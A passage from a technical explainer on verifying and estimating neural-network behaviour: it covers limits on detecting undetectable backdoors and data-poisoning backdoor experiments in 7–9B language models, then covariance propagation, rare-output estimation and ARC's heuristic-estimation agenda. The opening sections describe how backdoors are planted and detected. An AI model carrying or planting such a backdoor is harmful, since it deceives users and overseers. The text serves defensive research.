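This result limits verifiers as well as detectors. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could prove robustness for half of the honestly trained networks of this kind, at a radius that includes the backdoor's perturbations. It could never do so for a backdoored network, because the claim would be false. It would then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient, sound verifier must therefore fail to prove robustness at that radius for nearly all the honest networks too,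 even if they are robust.

Certificates based on small Lipschitz constants remain valid. A network with such a certificate has no backdoor within the certified radius, so this training procedure must almost never produce networks that an efficient method can certify at that radius.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the hidden-weight constructions a proof of concept. In practice, people train all of a network's layers, and it is unknown whether these backdoors would survive such training. Anyone who sees a triggered input and its original can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an input neutralises any backdoor whose perturbations are much smaller than the noise, even if the backdoor is never found. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design larger perturbations.

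More recent work shows that data poisoning, the most common way of planting backdoors, can't achieve this kind of secrecy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add training examples labelled according to a secret rule. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. The argument doesn't apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, which modify the network or its random weights directly.

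Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that were lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the attackers' models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders recovered it with 85–93%. When it depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers modulo 1,024, both sides scored about 50%, which is chance.

The defenders in this experiment were given labelled examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of words or phrases that all had to appear in the text, and the defender had to find examples by searching the backdoored model. The search worked for sets of up to eight words or phrases, but failed in most runs with sets of ten.

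## Can average-case estimates replace worst-case error bounds?

The small errors in a calculation mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but a sound bound has to allow for an input on which they all add up. This is why the bounds on the leftover part of the QK matrix were loose in the transformer that picks the largest number. One can give up the guarantee and estimate how large the error probably is, instead of accepting a loose bound or doing the extra arithmetic to tighten it.

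### How errors add up

If n errors, each equal to +e or −e, all have the same sign, their sum has magnitude n·e. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the sum is typically much smaller. Its square consists of n terms equal to e² and products of two different errors. Those products average zero, so the square averages n·e² and the sum has a typical size of e·√n. With 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the worst-case sum is 100 and the typical size is 1.

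Even small positive correlations between the errors can undo much of this cancellation. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average square of the total error becomes n·e²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 10,000 errors, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the typical total about ten times larger than it would be if the errors were uncorrelated.

The gap between typical and worst-case error widens with depth. Suppose every layer has 256 neurons and every weight is +1/16 or −1/16 at random. Each weight matrix then has a spectral norm of about 2 but roughly preserves the length of a typical vector, like the random matrices discussed earlier. Suppose also that each layer adds a new independent error with a root mean square of e per neuron, and ignore the ReLUs.

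| Layers | Typical error | Worst case from spectral norms | Worst case, neuron by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | e | e |
| 4 | 2e | 15e | 4,369e |
| 10 | 3.2e | 1,023e | 7 × 10¹⁰ e |

In the last column, e is the largest error in any neuron, and each neuron has its own bound, as in interval arithmetic. A neuron adds up 256 inputs with weights of size 1/16, so its error can be 16 times the largest error in its inputs.

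### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a general rule for making estimates of this kind. If we don't know how X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY by multiplying the average of X by the average of Y. We revise the estimate if we later find a connection between X and Y.

The paper's first example is pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating x and x + 2 as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. After all known corrections, the estimate is about 30% higher than the initial one. For x and x + 1, the same initial estimate is far too high, because one of the two numbers is always even.

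Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict without a complete proof. They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and its estimates should be consistent with any proofs it is given. They know of no estimator with all six.

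The simplest estimator for a logic circuit treats the inputs to every gate as independent. For one circuit with three input bits, this gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because the two gates that feed the output depend on a common input. A better estimator would track correlations between gates.

### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation applies this idea to neural networks. It starts with the mean m and covariance C of the inputs and updates both at every layer. For a linear layer z = Wx + b, the update is exact for any input distribution:

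```
mean of z        = Wm + b
covariance of z  = W C Wᵀ
```

The effect of a ReLU depends on the whole distribution, so the method assumes that z is normally distributed. Let a neuron's input have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let r = μ/σ. Write Φ(r) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below r, and φ(r) for its density there. Then

```
mean after ReLU          = μ Φ(r) + σ φ(r)
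mean square after ReLU   = (μ² + σ²) Φ(r) + μσ φ(r)
variance after ReLU      = mean square − (mean)²
covariance of i and j    ≈ Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) · Φ(rᵢ) · Φ(rⱼ)
```

Here Φ(r) is the probability that the neuron is active, which is also the average slope of its ReLU.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, and its two inputs have means 1 and 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.25. The value entering the ReLU has mean 2 and variance 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, so σ = 2 and r = 2/2 = 1. With Φ(1) = 0.84 and φ(1) = 0.24, the mean after the ReLU is 2.17, the mean square is 7.70 and the variance is 3.00. Running the neuron on the average input would give 2, because that calculation leaves out the 16% of inputs for which the ReLU outputs 0.

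The normal assumption can't be far wrong about this mean. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and the mean of |z| lies between 2 (the mean of z) and √8 ≈ 2.83 (its root mean square), so the mean of ReLU(z) lies between 2 and 2.41 for any distribution with this mean and variance. The assumption can be much less accurate for rare events. It implies that z exceeds 22 with probability about 10⁻²³, while Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that this probability is at most 1%.

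The covariance formula is also approximate, because it keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. It can be inaccurate when two neurons are strongly correlated. For the inputs t and −t from an earlier example, it gives −0.25, while the true covariance is −0.16. In a wide random network of width n, however, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n. At width 256 this is 1/16, and for neurons with mean zero the next term of the series is only 2% of the first.

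An average-case estimate can use low-rank structure without allowing for worst-case noise. Suppose a rank-k approximation leaves an error term E with no singular value above 0.5, and the layer has 768 independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical input has length about 28. For inputs of that length, a spectral bound has to allow an error of 0.5 × 28 = 14 along any unit output direction w, but the standard deviation of the error along w is the length of Eᵀw, which is at most 0.5. An average-case estimate could calculate the k strong directions carefully and treat the rest as noise of known variance.

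### Estimating rare outputs

Random sampling needs roughly 1/p samples to see an event of probability p once. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether other methods do better. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, each with vectors of width 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The task was to estimate how often a given token gets the highest logit when the input tokens are drawn independently from one of eight known distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code and Spanish text.

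For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find each token's true probability. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which samples mostly from inputs that are more likely to produce the target token and then reweights the results to correct for the bias. One raises or lowers the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can exploit interactions between tokens.

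The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The more ambitious one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the presumption of independence:

1. Record the final activations on random inputs, and rescale them so that their covariance is the identity matrix. This step is called whitening.
2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token.
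3. Split every activation into a part along that direction and a remainder. The two parts are uncorrelated over the sample.
4. Treat the parts as independent, and combine every first part with every remainder.

This produces n² artificial activations from n real ones. With n = 65,536, that is about 4.3 billion, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion.

Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat the simple normal fit. The normal fit barely beat using the same best constant for every token, which is how Wu and Hilton represent plain sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the random walk did better on larger models, and the one that treats tokens separately did better on smaller models.

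These scores somewhat overstate how accurate all the methods would be in practice. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a three-parameter formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, but someone estimating a really rare failure would not have such probabilities to fit. The tests also covered only single output tokens and independent input tokens, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that realistic failures would probably involve long outputs or actions.

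The independence step is weak because whitening makes activations uncorrelated, but not independent. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) or (0, −10). Its coordinates are uncorrelated and never both exceed 5, but treating them as independent gives that event a probability of 1/16. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that language-model activations have heavy tails and outliers that can survive whitening, and that the distortion mainly causes overestimates of rare-event probabilities. The sampled covariance also misses any direction absent from the sample.

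Importance sampling, by contrast, often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, so its estimate is zero, according to the same 2026 paper. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the output bits as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. They also point out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which uses failures someone has already found. An estimate based on activations might help reduce failures that nobody has found.

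### Beating sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors developed the idea, has since adopted a more concrete goal. Its 2025 research plan, *Competing with sampling*, conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimator can match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computation, if given a short explanation of the network's structure. "Mechanistic" is used informally to mean deducing an answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. For example, if a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, random sampling suggests that it probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs, whereas a mechanistic estimator counts those hundred results and keeps its previous estimate for the rest.

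An estimator that only matched sampling in the worst case would be a modest advance, but the hope is that it would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying the estimates gives 10⁻¹⁸ for the catastrophe. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

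This estimate depends on the conditions actually being independent. If one input in a billion triggers all three, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and three million samples would probably not include such an input. In the Center's example, understanding the network's structure establishes that the conditions are independent, so the difficulty becomes gaining that understanding.

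The first full result covers networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend covariance propagation to higher cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and covariance, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Tracking cumulants up to order K shrinks the mean squared error like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. They prove that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small target errors, their best algorithm matches sampling's accuracy with about 1/n of the computation. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they ran most of their experiments with ReLU.

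At width 256, with normally distributed inputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. The researchers conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ with the number of hidden layers L, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Their comparisons count arithmetic operations, but their unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

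The algorithm's accuracy depends heavily on whether errors cancel. The covariance formula above is accurate for two different neurons but poor for a neuron's covariance with itself. For a standard normal input, it gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34. It would underestimate every neuron's variance, so these errors would not average out in a wider network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately and make a similar correction at higher orders. When they removed these corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width.

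They also tested rare events by replacing the final ReLU with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Using as much computation as 5,695 random samples require, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero at these probabilities. The algorithm beat every baseline until probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

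### What training changes

A trained network can violate the assumptions under which errors cancel. Suppose the estimated means of 256 neurons are each off by 0.01. If the output weights are +1 or −1 at random, the output estimate is typically off by 0.16. If their signs instead match those of the errors, as can happen after training, it is off by 2.56.

The Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one wide, random hidden layer and a trained output layer. The output weights can make high-order cumulants matter more than low-order ones, so leaving them out may lose most of the answer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues did use gradient descent on their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, which they suggest may be because the network loses randomness as it trains.

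One proposal is to treat trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. An SVD gives a crude first version of this split if singular values outside the range expected from random weights are counted as structure and the rest as noise. However, the earlier experiment with a "lazy" image classifier showed that a network can depend on weights that look random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which deviations from normal to track, and updating that advice after every training step. If producing the advice took as much computation as the training itself, the total computation would double, which the Center considers well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

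This plan assumes that large errors happen for a reason. Suppose an estimator that assumes independence gives a circuit a 50% chance of outputting 1, but the true figure is 49%, and a gap that size is very unlikely to be a coincidence for that circuit. The gap might come from gates that share inputs, which could be included in an explanation. Or perhaps only ten input bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls the general claim the no-coincidence principle. It also proposes a test, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. An estimator that always underestimated variances in the way described above would fail that test. Nobody has proved the principle, and an explanation may exist without anyone being able to find it.

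### Estimates against an adversary

An adversary can mislead a heuristic estimator using only true information. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 numbers, 50 of them +1 and 50 −1, and the estimator assigns each a default value of 0. Someone who supplies correct proofs about only the positive numbers moves the estimate from 0, which is correct, to 50. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments can make an estimate worse, and that someone searching for misleading arguments will usually find them.

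Whoever chooses the weights has a similar advantage. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues think that handling trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the training history or the selection process. The Alignment Research Center goes further and argues that the estimator doesn't need to verify the explanation it receives. If a training procedure tries many networks and keeps one with an unusually high output, someone watching can report this, but there may be no short proof of it from the weights.

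This is a reasonable answer for a developer who controls the whole training run, but it doesn't help someone who receives a finished model from a stranger, such as the victims of the undetectable backdoors in the previous section. The Center's version with verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, and the Center doubts that this is feasible.

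An adversary may also choose the input, in which case even a perfect average provides little information. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in deployment. They add that catastrophe would have to be defined very strictly, or random inputs could trigger it by accident. If every eight-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely, a single bad prompt has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. Ruling it out would require an estimate accurate to that level, which amounts to a worst-case guarantee.

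Proponents of estimates, including Christiano and colleagues, expect formal proof to be impossible for many questions about modern machine learning, because a proof has to exclude every possible correlation, while an estimate only has to include the important ones. They also argue that an estimate can explain why a network behaves as it does, which a test score can't, even if the explanation isn't certain. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who has returned to lead the Center, calls its agenda "an ambitious bet". A mathematician who reviewed the programme in *ARC's research agenda* found the mathematics solid but its value for safety unclear.
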